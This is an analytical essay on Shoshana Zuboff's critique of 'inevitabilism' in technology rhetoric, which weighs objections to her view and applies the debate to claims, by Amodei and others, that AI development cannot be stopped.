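# Inevitabilism: Shoshana Zuboff's critique of presenting technology as unstoppable

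## What Zuboff means by inevitabilism

Inevitabilism is the doctrine that a particular technological future must arrive, so adapting to it is the only sensible response. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, used the word in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) to criticize how technology companies talk about products that collect personal data, as though nobody had chosen to build them that way or could choose otherwise. She argues that people who accept this description stop asking whether to allow the products at all. Critics have since applied the word to talk about large language models.

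Calling a forecast inevitabilist does not show that it is wrong, and things that people called unstoppable have sometimes arrived. Whether the charge holds up depends largely on what exactly someone has called inevitable. Zuboff directs it at claims about something fairly narrow, a way of making money.

### Surveillance capitalism

Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for a business model that takes people's experience as free raw material, turns it into predictions of their behaviour and sells those predictions. Zuboff traces the model to Google around 2001 in her 2019 New Labor Forum article, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*. Until then, Google had used its search records mainly to improve its search engine. When the dot-com crash brought pressure from investors, the company also began using those records to predict which advertisements each user would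 click on. Zuboff calls the data that a company gathers beyond what its service needs "behavioral surplus". Advertisers paid for the predictions, while users supplied the raw material and were neither buyers nor sellers. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

The argument about inevitability depends on the order of events. Google's search engine and its logs existed before the business model did, and the company's leaders had declared their dislike of advertising before they gave way. In *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with the Observer columnist John Naughton (2019), Zuboff said of surveillance capitalism, "It lives in history, not in technological inevitability." One may doubt how free the choice was, since a company short of money and rich in data had an obvious temptation, and Zuboff herself writes of economic "laws of motion". But the pressure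 she describes came from investors, and nothing in the software required Google to adopt the model.

Ella Hafermalz (2021), in *Book Review*, reports that Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies between 2012 and 2015, with a combined 586 years of experience in the industry. The book uses these interviews only occasionally, however. Most of its roughly 650 pages draw on patents, earnings calls, speeches and company policies, and Hafermalz thought that this reliance on public statements tilted the picture towards what vendors boast of. This weakens Zuboff's account of what the technology can do, but it matters less for inevitabilism, because there she is studying the talk itself. Even so, we can't tell from speeches whether the speakers meant to discourage resistance or whether any listeners were discouraged.

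### A rhetoric and a theory

Inevitabilism differs from technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The two are easy to confuse, and Naughton conflated them in the interview when he called the inevitability narrative "technological determinism on steroids". Determinism is a theory about causes. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes a naive version in which technology develops as "the sole result of an internal dynamic". A historian can hold such a view about the printing press without selling anything or giving advice, and other historians can test it against the record.

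Inevitabilist rhetoric has a practical purpose, which is to get an audience to prepare for one future that the speaker has picked out. The speaker need not believe in technological determinism. He may think that consumer demand or competition between companies makes the outcome certain, or he may have no view of history and simply want to launch a product. The rhetoric can also be effective if determinism is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes as its epigraph a line on this point by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen: technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Refuting determinism would therefore leave plenty of inevitabilist talk unaffected. A company may also use a sound forecast to avoid a question about its own conduct.

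### From a commercial choice to a fact of nature

Zuboff argues that companies present decisions they could have made differently as inherent features of technology. Her clearest example is Google's handling of search histories. The public first learned in 2009 that Google kept them indefinitely. Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, explained that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff replies that surveillance capitalism retains the information, not search engines. Schmidt had described his company's policy as if it were a property of search engines in general.

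Schmidt's remark supports Zuboff's point because it leaves out that people decided how long to keep a record, whether to keep it attached to a person and what else to do with it. He did not say that search engines must keep the data, though, and his sentence can be read as a plain report of what the industry did. Some retention also has a technical use, since by Zuboff's own account Google learned from its logs how to give better results. She calls the remark a classic of misdirection, which imputes a motive that the quotation alone cannot establish.

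Zuboff thinks capitalism has long hidden inside "the Trojan horse of technology", so that the public takes its excesses for "the inexorable expression of the machines it employs". In Time magazine in 2019, she wrote that companies falsely present their methods as "inevitable consequences of digital technologies".

Once people accept that a practice comes with the technology, they stop asking whether they want it, because that question makes sense only if they could refuse. They discuss how to live with it instead, such as which settings to change, what to teach children, and how workers should retrain. These discussions can be useful, and the people having them may be sincere, but they have already conceded that the practice can't be refused. *Don’t Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*, Smith School of Business' account of a talk Zuboff gave at Queen's University in Canada, compares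 the message of today's companies with the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Adapts." Zuboff told the audience that inevitability rhetoric is "designed to render us helpless and passive".

Because surveillance capitalism is "an economic creation", Zuboff writes, a democracy may debate, constrain or outlaw it. If data collection were an inherent part of digital technology, a law against it would be futile. Her precedent is the industrial economy of a century ago, when Americans acting as workers and as customers fought its worst injustices and eventually won legislation that limited supply and demand.

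The first two steps are about language, which a reader can check against what executives have said, but the other two are about an effect on the public, which is harder to show. Zuboff points to dozens of surveys since 2008 in which substantial majorities in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere rejected the practices of surveillance capitalism, even as those practices spread. She attributes this gap partly to a feeling of inevitability, but also to people's dependence on the services, their need for inclusion, the secrecy of the methods and the novelty of the business, and she has listed sixteen conditions in all. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, instead emphasizes an American democracy that "stood down". By her account, inevitabilism helped surveillance capitalism spread, but it would be too much to say that the rhetoric produced it.

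### The Aware Home and the Nest thermostat

In nearly every version of the argument, Zuboff says that digital technology is easy to imagine without surveillance capitalism, while surveillance capitalism is impossible to imagine without digital technology. In other words, the technology is necessary but not sufficient for the business model. A defender of the companies could object that the alternative is only hypothetical, so Zuboff offers a real example.

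Zuboff's example is the Aware Home, a project that engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology began at the end of the 1990s. According to the law professor Scott Skinner-Thompson's summary of her account in *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense*, the house would monitor its residents closely, but in a closed loop in which the information would serve the residents and stay on their own computers. Zuboff contrasts this with the Nest thermostat, which also learns a household's habits but sends what it learns to the company.

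The engineers' own paper supports Zuboff's main point, though its details fit her account less neatly. In *The Aware Home*, Kidd, Orr and colleagues (1999) planned a house that would monitor its occupants far more closely than any thermostat. It would have cameras, radio tags on keys and wallets, and floor tiles that could identify who was walking on them from the force of each footstep, with more than 90 per cent accuracy in a group of about ten people. The system would also track the occupants' medical conditions. The engineers therefore saw a clear need to give occupants "knowledge and control of the distribution of this information". One method they "may use" was to store personal data on a computer worn by the resident, and they expected privacy to become a bigger concern as the systems developed.

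Some of the information was also meant to leave the house. One aim was to let elderly people stay in their own homes, so the system would show adult children how active their parents were and help alert outside services in a crisis. "Closed loop" is therefore not quite accurate, though the plan does include the principle that the people being observed should control where the observations go.

Nest Labs, which Google bought in 2014 for $3.2 billion, has most of the control over its thermostat. Noto La Diega and Walden (2016), two lawyers at the University of London, examined the documents that governed the product in Britain for *Contracting for the 'Internet of Things'*. They found that the thermostat regularly sent data to Nest and that partner companies received some of it under their own terms. An owner who rejected the terms of service had to disconnect the device from the account and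 stop using the services. Zuboff adds that an owner who refuses the terms loses the updates that keep the device reliable, which she says could lead to frozen pipes and failed smoke alarms.

This study is also the source of a figure that has been reported in different ways. According to the Smith School's account of the Queen's talk, a Nest buyer faces 1,000 pages of contracts, while Zuboff writes of "nearly a thousand so-called contracts" in the New Labor Forum article. Contracts is the right unit, since Noto La Diega and Walden give no page count. Their own tally is "at least 13 legal items" for a British customer who wants a full picture of everyone's rights and duties. A page later they remark, with an exclamation mark, that a thousand agreements "may apply" once one adds the terms of every car, lock, lamp and app that can connect to the thermostat. The tally of thirteen is the more reliable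 figure, and it is enough to support the point.

A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of technical necessity, and the Aware Home is one. Its engineers wanted a sensing house and knew how to build one, but saw no need for the builder to own the data. Nest's own hardware also supports this conclusion. Noto La Diega and Walden note that its devices could stay connected to one another when the household's internet connection failed, so at least part of the system could work without the company's servers.

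The comparison doesn't address the claim that data-collecting devices will outsell private ones because data subsidises their price. The Aware Home never had to find customers. It was a laboratory with two apartments, its first occupants were to be students on the project, and its initial funding came through the State of Georgia Research Alliance. Someone could accept everything in the 1999 paper and still hold that data-collecting devices will win, because that forecast is about markets and the law that governs them. Answering it would require evidence about markets.

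### Earlier critics

Zuboff was not the first to criticize claims that technology is inevitable. L. M. Sacasas, who returns to the subject in relation to AI in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, looks back to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Sacasas argues that there are choices to be made, that it is convenient to imagine otherwise, and that, as Weizenbaum knew, making them takes courage.

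In MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), Winner criticized the vocabulary of books about the new millennium as absurdly old-fashioned. In one of them, the economist Lester Thurow described technological change as a "tectonic force". Winner wrote that historians who look closely at how a technology develops find choices and conflicts. Household refrigerators, for example, run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago. He also warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a trend probably will become inescapable if everyone believes it is and acts on that belief.

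In 2012 Sacasas gave the complaint a comic name, the "Borg Complex", after the aliens in *Star Trek* who announce that resistance is futile before they absorb their victims. In The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex* (2013), he defines it as the condition of any writer or technologist who asserts or assumes that resistance to technology is futile. The symptoms include calling critics Luddites and warning of a bleak future for people who hold out. He notes that the diagnosis identifies a rhetorical stance and "does not necessarily invalidate the claims being made".

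Winner remarked on the lecture fees and book contracts that come to prophets, and Sacasas listed commercial self-interest among several sources of the Borg Complex, along with apathy and sincere belief in determinism. One example in The Frailest Thing's *The Borg Complex Case Files* is Phil Libin, the head of the software company Evernote, which was planning products for glasses that display information. He predicted that within as little as three years it would seem "barbaric" to go without such glasses.

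In Zuboff's version, the question of who profits becomes central and more specific. She asks what revenue depends on the feature described as unavoidable, and whether the technology would still need that feature without the revenue. Asking this about Schmidt's remark separates the records a search engine needs to search well from those Google needed to sell predictions. It is less useful against a forecast like Libin's, where the technology itself is the product. Evernote stood to gain from the glasses and Libin was wrong about them, but a company can just as easily stand to gain from a forecast that is right.

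## Objections to Zuboff's concept, and the replies

Zuboff says surveillance capitalism was never inevitable, yet she often describes its companies as having no choice. Reviewers have accused her of the determinism she attacks in others, and of believing what the companies claim about their power over users. Another objection, to the concept itself, is that knowing why someone makes a forecast does not show that it is false.

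### Economic "laws of motion"

In the New Labor Forum article, Zuboff explains that writers have used "laws of motion", a metaphor taken from Newton, to describe the "necessary and predictable features" of industrial capitalism. She thinks surveillance capitalism has further laws of its own. She derives them in steps, and a company never seems able to stop at any of them. A company that sells predictions needs accurate ones. Accuracy depends on the volume of data, so the company must collect as much as it can, which she calls the extraction imperative. Competition then makes volume insufficient, so companies look for more varied and more intimate data, from the car and the living room to the tone of a person's voice. Finally, they learn that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. She calls the pressure behind these last two steps the prediction imperative.

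In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review for The Baffler, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2019) quotes Zuboff's remark that expecting Google to start protecting privacy is like telling Henry Ford to give up mass production and build his cars by hand, or "asking a giraffe to shorten its neck". He comments that these imperatives are almost evolutionary, and that no policy has ever shortened a giraffe's neck. DiBella (2019), writing for the London School of Economics' book review blog, explicitly accuses Zuboff of inconsistency, arguing that she opposes inevitabilism but that ideology directs events in her own theory of history. He also notes that she keeps away from Marxism because she considers it economically deterministic. Yet a line in her own article could be read as economically deterministic too: "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet."

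Zuboff's defenders can reply that the necessity she describes is conditional. If the law lets companies take people's data without asking, and investors demand growth, then a company that sells predictions has to behave as she describes. But a legislature can change the law or, as she says, outlaw the practice. Her giraffe comparison contradicts this theory, because no legislature can shorten a giraffe's neck. Her Ford comparison fits it, because legislatures can regulate car factories and did so in the last century.

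This removes the contradiction, but it also limits what she can criticize the companies for. An executive who says that his firm must track its users because its competitors do may be right, given the present rules. Zuboff can't object to the word "must", since she uses it too. She can only object that he leaves out the rules, as Schmidt did when he spoke of search engines in general, so his listeners never learn that people could change those rules.

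Morozov also objects that the imperatives explain nothing (this part of his review is summarized in Spanish by cristobalrn, 2021). In his reading, the book claims that surveillance capitalists practise surveillance capitalism because its imperatives demand it, which is a tautology. He thinks Zuboff relies on this claim wherever she lacks evidence. His simpler explanation is that technology companies, like all companies, seek long-term profit and extract data where doing so helps. Uber lost billions of dollars a year, and he thinks investors still financed it because they hoped it would beat its competitors, not because they wanted its data. If he is right, Zuboff overstates how necessary surveillance is even under present rules, because a company that finds a better source of profit, such as renting out computing power, can stop it. This would weaken her theory of capitalism but support her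 case against inevitability.

The conditional reply also assumes that someone can change the rules, and Zuboff makes this hard to believe. She describes users who depend on the services, cannot leave them and suffer a "psychic numbing". In her 2022 article, she argues that regulation will fail unless it abolishes the underlying operations that turn people into commodities. In *The Surveillance Business*, published in New Left Review, Rob Lucas argues that Zuboff treats the state as a neutral, passive body with some bad laws, although the American state has usually led technological change. His example is TRW, a corporation that in the 1970s had close ties to the CIA and gathered data on tens of millions of consumers to sell to potential creditors. A government that has its own uses for such data has a reason not to change the rules.

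There is also evidence that technology can be resisted, some of it in Zuboff's own book. Lucas mentions her account of Cold War experiments in modifying the behaviour of prisoners and patients, which ended after a legislative backlash. Hafermalz points to Germany's resistance to Google Street View. DiBella, who feared that the book would leave readers paralysed, complained that it omitted hopeful cases such as San Francisco's ordinance against facial recognition software and the walkouts by Google workers that ended a collaboration with the US military. Broader laws have had less effect, according to Lucas, who writes that after the EU's data protection regulation of 2016 and California's privacy act of 2018, organizations adjusted their newsletter sign-ups and "the data overlords marched on". Zuboff still looks to legislation. In *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher* (El País, 2025), Nagovitch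 reports that Zuboff applauds the EU's efforts to curb the big technology companies.

The conditional reply therefore shows that Zuboff doesn't contradict herself, but not that the rules are likely to change. Doubting that they will is a political forecast, which her history of Google can't refute.

### Whether she believes the companies' boasts

Hafermalz thinks that the book's deterministic tone may help the companies. She compares it with *The Technological Society*, in which the French philosopher Jacques Ellul described people trapped in a technical system. If readers accept that Google and Facebook can predict and modify behaviour until free will disappears, advertisers have more reason to pay for the service. But the companies' power over behaviour may be much smaller than that. In 2018 advertisers brought a class action alleging that Facebook had misled them about how many people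 their ads could reach, and a former employee compared the company's figure to "a made-up PR number". Hafermalz adds that the personality profiling behind Cambridge Analytica's political campaigns lacks empirical evaluation.

This objection is awkward for a critic of corporate rhetoric. Zuboff distrusts executives' claims that a practice is unavoidable but much more readily believes their claims that it is effective, although they have a commercial interest in both.

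Lucas also argues that consumers' limited money restricts how many guaranteed sales a company could offer. Each guarantee that a particular person would buy a particular product would leave less for every other seller, so the company could not offer guarantees to all its clients at once. He concludes that improving predictions is profitable only while several advertisers keep chasing the same customers. This would put a ceiling on the prediction imperative, which Zuboff describes as a drive towards total certainty. The ceiling may be higher than Lucas thinks, though, since a company that could decide where a household's limited budget went could auction that decision to the highest bidder. His other argument for a limit is stronger. Advertising is a cost to the firms that buy it, so companies that live on advertising depend on the profits of everyone else and can't easily take over the whole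 economy.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow titled one chapter of his *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) "How monopolies, not mind control, drive surveillance capitalism". In a summary on Boing Boing (2020), he shares Zuboff's alarm about the companies but denies that AI lets them brainwash people. As the bookshop Red Emma's describes his argument, Facebook and Google have no "mind-control rays" that could make someone join an extremist group, but they profit from people who already want to join one and make it easy for them to find each other.

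According to Hafermalz, Zuboff answers the argument about monopoly by saying that breaking up the companies would only produce more surveillance capitalists. A traditional monopolist corners a market to raise prices, whereas these companies try to control the supply of data, and smaller successors would want the same data. Asked to choose between surveillance capitalism and monopoly as the problem, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020) writes "I think it's both" in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, because surveillance capitalism has harms of its own and tolerating monopolies is also very damaging.

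The dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the question of inevitability. Doctorow's explanation leaves the outcome as open as Zuboff's does, because monopolies depend on how governments write and enforce competition law. *AI doomerism is misplaced* (Farah, 2026) presents his later argument that AI's dominance is not inevitable either. *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) describes him as wanting people to be angry about monopoly without being blindly terrified of AI.

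Zuboff's case against inevitability also doesn't depend on the predictions being good. Even if advertisers were overpaying, Google could still have chosen whether to collect data for them. Some of the people she quotes claim only a modest effect. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that if his methods moved just five per cent of people, those people had still done something they otherwise would not have done. An influence of that size could be worth a great deal to a retailer while leaving most people able to object to it. Her claims about the loss of free will, however, need evidence that the methods work on a far larger scale, and on that point Hafermalz's objection stands.

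### A seller can be right

Zuboff asks who profits when a technology is presented as inevitable. If the people making a forecast stand to profit from it, that is a good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is true. In the 1840s, promoters sold shares by promising that railways would cover Britain. Many of the investors lost money, but railways did cover Britain.

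The best evidence that some technologies are hard to avoid is simultaneous invention, since people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a similar invention at the same office. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. So many coincidences would be very unlikely if each one had depended on a single exceptional mind. It seems more probable that once the necessary parts and knowledge exist, somebody will put them together.

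Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, built a general theory on this evidence in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He argues that technology has a direction that inventors don't set. He compares it with biological evolution, in which eyes arose separately in many lineages, and argues that early peoples on different continents developed their tools in roughly the same order.

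Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that the world would have had the telephone without Bell, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented it, because nobody was trying to. Bell and Gray had both been working on ways to improve the telegraph, for the same market and under a patent system that rewarded whoever came first. What inventors do when everyone encourages them doesn't show what they would do if governments and customers together discouraged them. Ogburn and Thomas's list also omits whatever people could have made but didn't. And an invention can exist for decades without many people using it.

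Kelly accepts that much is not inevitable. In *The Inevitable* (2016) he writes that telephony was bound to come but the iPhone was not, and that the internet could have been a nonprofit system instead of a commercial one. The telephone's history supports him, because its arrival did not determine who would own it. In the United States a private company came to run most of the network, while in Britain the Post Office took over nearly all of it in 1912.

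In the same book, however, Kelly urges readers to work with the nature of digital technology instead of struggling against it, and he says mass tracking and surveillance are here to stay. Independent invention can't support that conclusion, because the conclusion is about how people will use the technology and on whose terms. By Kelly's own account, the invention of a technology doesn't settle either question.

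### Three claims in one word

A person who calls a technology inevitable may mean that it will arrive even if everyone acts together to stop it, that no single company or country can prevent it by abstaining, or that people should accept it and adapt. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single company or country can prevent a technology, but weak evidence that collective action would fail. It doesn't support the advice to adapt, which is a judgement about what people ought to do.

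Workers' Liberty (2019) begins a review of Zuboff's book with My Friend Cayla, a doll that went on sale in 2014 and answered children's questions through an internet connection. The doll collected data from the child's speech for targeted advertising, and its own speech included product placement. Germany banned it, but American shops still sold it when the review appeared.

The single-actor claim was true of Cayla, because Germany could not keep the doll off the American market. But it did not follow that Germany should accept the doll, since the ban changed what German shops could sell to German children. Even if the unconditional claim were true of the general technology, and talking toys were going to reach every country whatever anyone did, a government would still have to decide whether the maker could store what a child said and whether the doll could advertise, which it does not need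 to do to answer questions.

Neither forecast justifies the advice without a further claim, such as that the advertising is as unavoidable as the talking, or that resistance would do more harm than good. Either claim may be true in a particular case, but it needs its own evidence.

Forecasts matter to anyone deciding what to do. If talking toys were certain to arrive everywhere, campaigning to prevent them would be wasted effort, and campaigners would do better to demand rules about recordings. A national ban on Cayla could protect German children whatever other countries did, because the toy listened to the child playing with it. A ban in one country achieves much less against a technology that can do harm from abroad.

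## The claim that AI is coming regardless

People who say that AI is coming regardless may mean that nobody could stop it, or only that no single company could. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, makes both claims in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He published the essay on 26 January 2026, mainly to warn about the dangers of AI. He thinks that systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could exist within one or two years, with millions of copies working at once. He calls the period ahead a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei proposes many remedies, so he is much less fatalistic about the consequences of powerful AI than about its arrival.

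### Whether anyone could stop it

Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself once someone combines enough data and computing power. In his view, its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company does not build it, he writes, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic world stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. The only slowdown he considers possible is "a slight moderation", in which democracies deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

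A simple recipe makes it hard for any one company to prevent AI. Governments acting together might still manage it, because the recipe also requires enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Amodei's own proposal relies on this. He thinks export controls could slow authoritarian countries "for a few years", and he adds in a footnote that such controls "appear to mostly just work". Governments that can hold back an unwilling rival by controlling chips could do the same to their own companies. Amodei doubts that they would, with rivals still building and trillions of dollars a year at stake. He reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic has asked for, which gives his doubt some weight, but the doubt is a forecast about politics and has little to do with the invention of the transistor.

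He also says in the essay that believing doom to be inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could be self-fulfilling too, since a government that believes this will not try to slow it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim unconditionally that AI is coming. They founded the company Mechanize to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Like Kelly, they argue from simultaneous inventions, such as the process for smelting aluminium that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered separately in 1886. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model just two years later.

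Nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult, or Bell and Gray. But Barnett and colleagues also discuss failed attempts at prevention. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. These cases are good reasons to expect that one country will fail to keep a useful technology from everyone else. They don't test the unconditional claim, because the countries able to use each technology did not all agree to hold it back.

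Their argument about AI itself is economic. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them, and that any nation that declines the machines will fall far behind. This argument explains why buyers would still want the technology after a ban, which a list of simultaneous inventions can't explain. But it also assumes that the rules of the market are fixed. A state could tax the robots or reserve some jobs for people, as most states now do with judges, although the temptation to drop those rules would be large and permanent. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the three founders, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can still make some technologies develop faster than others.

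### The replaceability argument

Amodei's remark that others would build AI "nearly as fast" is a version of the replaceability argument: if one developer abstains, another will build the same thing, so abstaining changes little. This is probably true of any single AI developer, because the leading companies use similar methods, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers.

"Nearly as fast" still leaves a gap, so one company's withdrawal can change what happens. Suppose that Company A will reach some new capability in January and Company B in April. If A withdraws, the capability arrives three months later, and software firms could use that time to repair flaws that the new system would have helped criminals find. B, instead of A, then decides what the system will refuse to do, who may test it before release and what it costs. Those terms may be hard to change once customers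 have built products around them. The withdrawal could also do harm, because B may be more careless than A, or it may hire A's staff and finish in March.

Companies A to D can each truthfully say that withdrawing alone would delay the capability by at most three months. If all four withdrew, the delay would be a year. So the replaceability argument gives a company a reason not to withdraw alone, but no reason to oppose a law that would bind all five.

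A company also can't use the argument to show that its own participation does any good. If developers are interchangeable, it makes little difference whether a company joins them or leaves. A company that stays in to keep someone careful at the front must believe that developers behave differently, even if they would all finish at about the same time. Amodei gives some evidence that they do when he welcomes the fact that "at least some companies" have said they will bear commercial costs to stop their models from helping bioterrorists. This is a serious case for staying in, but it depends on whether the company is more careful than the others, which a forecast about their speed can't establish.

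Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They want to hasten automation because it could bring medical cures that extend the lives of billions of people now alive, and they end with a job advertisement for help to "accelerate the inevitable". If a few years matter that much, so does a company's decision to speed up automation or hold off. Someone who thinks full automation is dangerous can use the same reasoning to argue for delay.

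### Applying Zuboff's word to AI

In a short blog post, *The sound of inevitability*, Renner applies Zuboff's word "inevitabilism" to how people talk about language models. A friend who won debating competitions had told him that the only trick is to frame the conversation in your own terms. Renner thinks technology executives do this by getting people to ask how they will adapt to AI instead of whether they want it. His examples include a remark by Ginni Rometty, a former head of IBM, that AI will not replace humans but that those who use it will replace those who don't, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng's line, "AI is the new electricity."

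Rometty's remark fits the charge of inevitabilism well, since it turns a forecast into a warning to anyone who declines the technology. Ng's comparison of AI to electricity fits less well, because a listener could take it as an argument for regulation. Electricity spread almost everywhere, but governments decided who could sell it, at what price and under which safety rules.

Renner adds that he isn't convinced that language models are the future, and is "certainly not convinced" that they are the future he wants. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, which counts against the first doubt. But such wide use doesn't mean that the technology had to spread at this speed or on these terms, and it has no bearing on what Renner should want.

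The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems already affect their citizens. AGI means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The institute calls it "the argument to end all other arguments" because a company can claim a future benefit of almost any size to justify a present harm. Eric Schmidt, for instance, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change.

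Their best evidence against inevitability is the American government's support for its AI companies. Under both Biden and Trump, they write, the government used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push these companies ahead. If AI were going to arrive at the same speed anyway, this help would be pointless. A defender of inevitability could answer that the help only affects which country leads, but that would still mean governments can influence who owns the technology and whose rules apply to it.

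The institute's doubts about the technology have held up less well. Its researchers wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models" and cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In January 2026 Amodei reported that models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their programming to AI. Such doubts are also a poor basis for arguing that people can choose whether to allow AGI, because if it were impossible there would be nothing to decide. Critics who rely on AGI being impossible will seem refuted by every new capability, although people may be just as free to refuse a powerful technology as a weak one.

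In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AGI to remake society "transformationalists" and their opponents sceptics. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether technical progress will keep accelerating or level off. They think science cannot settle any of these questions, which seems too strong, since evidence sometimes contradicts a forecast. By their own account, the forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent. More usefully, they point out that anyone who regards AGI as certain needs to be sure of the answers to all three questions. They also argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed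 it was, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays by two of those competitors, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Both essays were published in the autumn of 2024, and Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage of human history. Altman condenses years of research and investment into three words, "deep learning worked", which leave out everyone who decided to pay for it. Barkett objects that neither essay mentions a slower pace or a different kind of governance. This criticism would be less fair to what Amodei wrote in January 2026, when he raised the possibility of stopping and gave reasons against it that a reader can dispute. Barkett makes no claim about whether the essays persuaded anyone.

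### The Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how lawmakers talk about inevitability. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI, held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. She grouped short passages by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with national values and interests.

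William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Anyone can read the published algorithms, he said, and send the software anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". This is a fair description of software, but the chips his company sells have to be physically shipped.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI as futile. Blumenthal's reasoning is odd for a legislator, because Congress could have supplied the missing rules. But he may only have been predicting what companies and his colleagues would do, and he still pursued regulation. In September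 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would have required developers of the most advanced models to obtain a licence.

Leach's method can show which ideas recurred, who voiced them and what senators used them to argue, but not whether the senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and Dally did not testify until the third. Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but she lists only eight of the 21 witnesses solely in that category. To measure influence, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed beforehand, or compare them with colleagues who heard different witnesses.

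She also notices that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would hold it back. They could reply that AI will arrive somewhere whatever Congress does, but that heavy regulation could end the American lead. That reply is consistent, but it replaces the claim that nobody can stop AI with the race argument.

### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thought that people worried about AI had dismissed restraint too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that anyone who fears a machine that could annihilate humanity should at least consider preventing people from building it. According to Matuschak's notes on the piece, she contrasts the extraordinary ambition of people who build AI with how readily they give up on slowing it because coordination seems hard.

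AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held off because it might harm others. This strict definition excludes technologies that people abandoned because they didn't pay. Nuclear power in the United States fits only in part, because high construction costs as well as public fear discouraged utilities. Barnett and colleagues add that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas could do the same job almost as cheaply.

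Human cloning fits better. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, yet nobody has proved that they have cloned a child, and dozens of countries forbid it. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a genuine counterexample, but they point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They are right that the temptation is weak. A company that cloned a brilliant engineer would have to wait twenty years for the clone to grow up, and the clone might not choose engineering, whereas a company that improves its AI can sell the result within months. Cloning shows that law and professional norms can hold across many countries for a generation when breaking them would earn little money.

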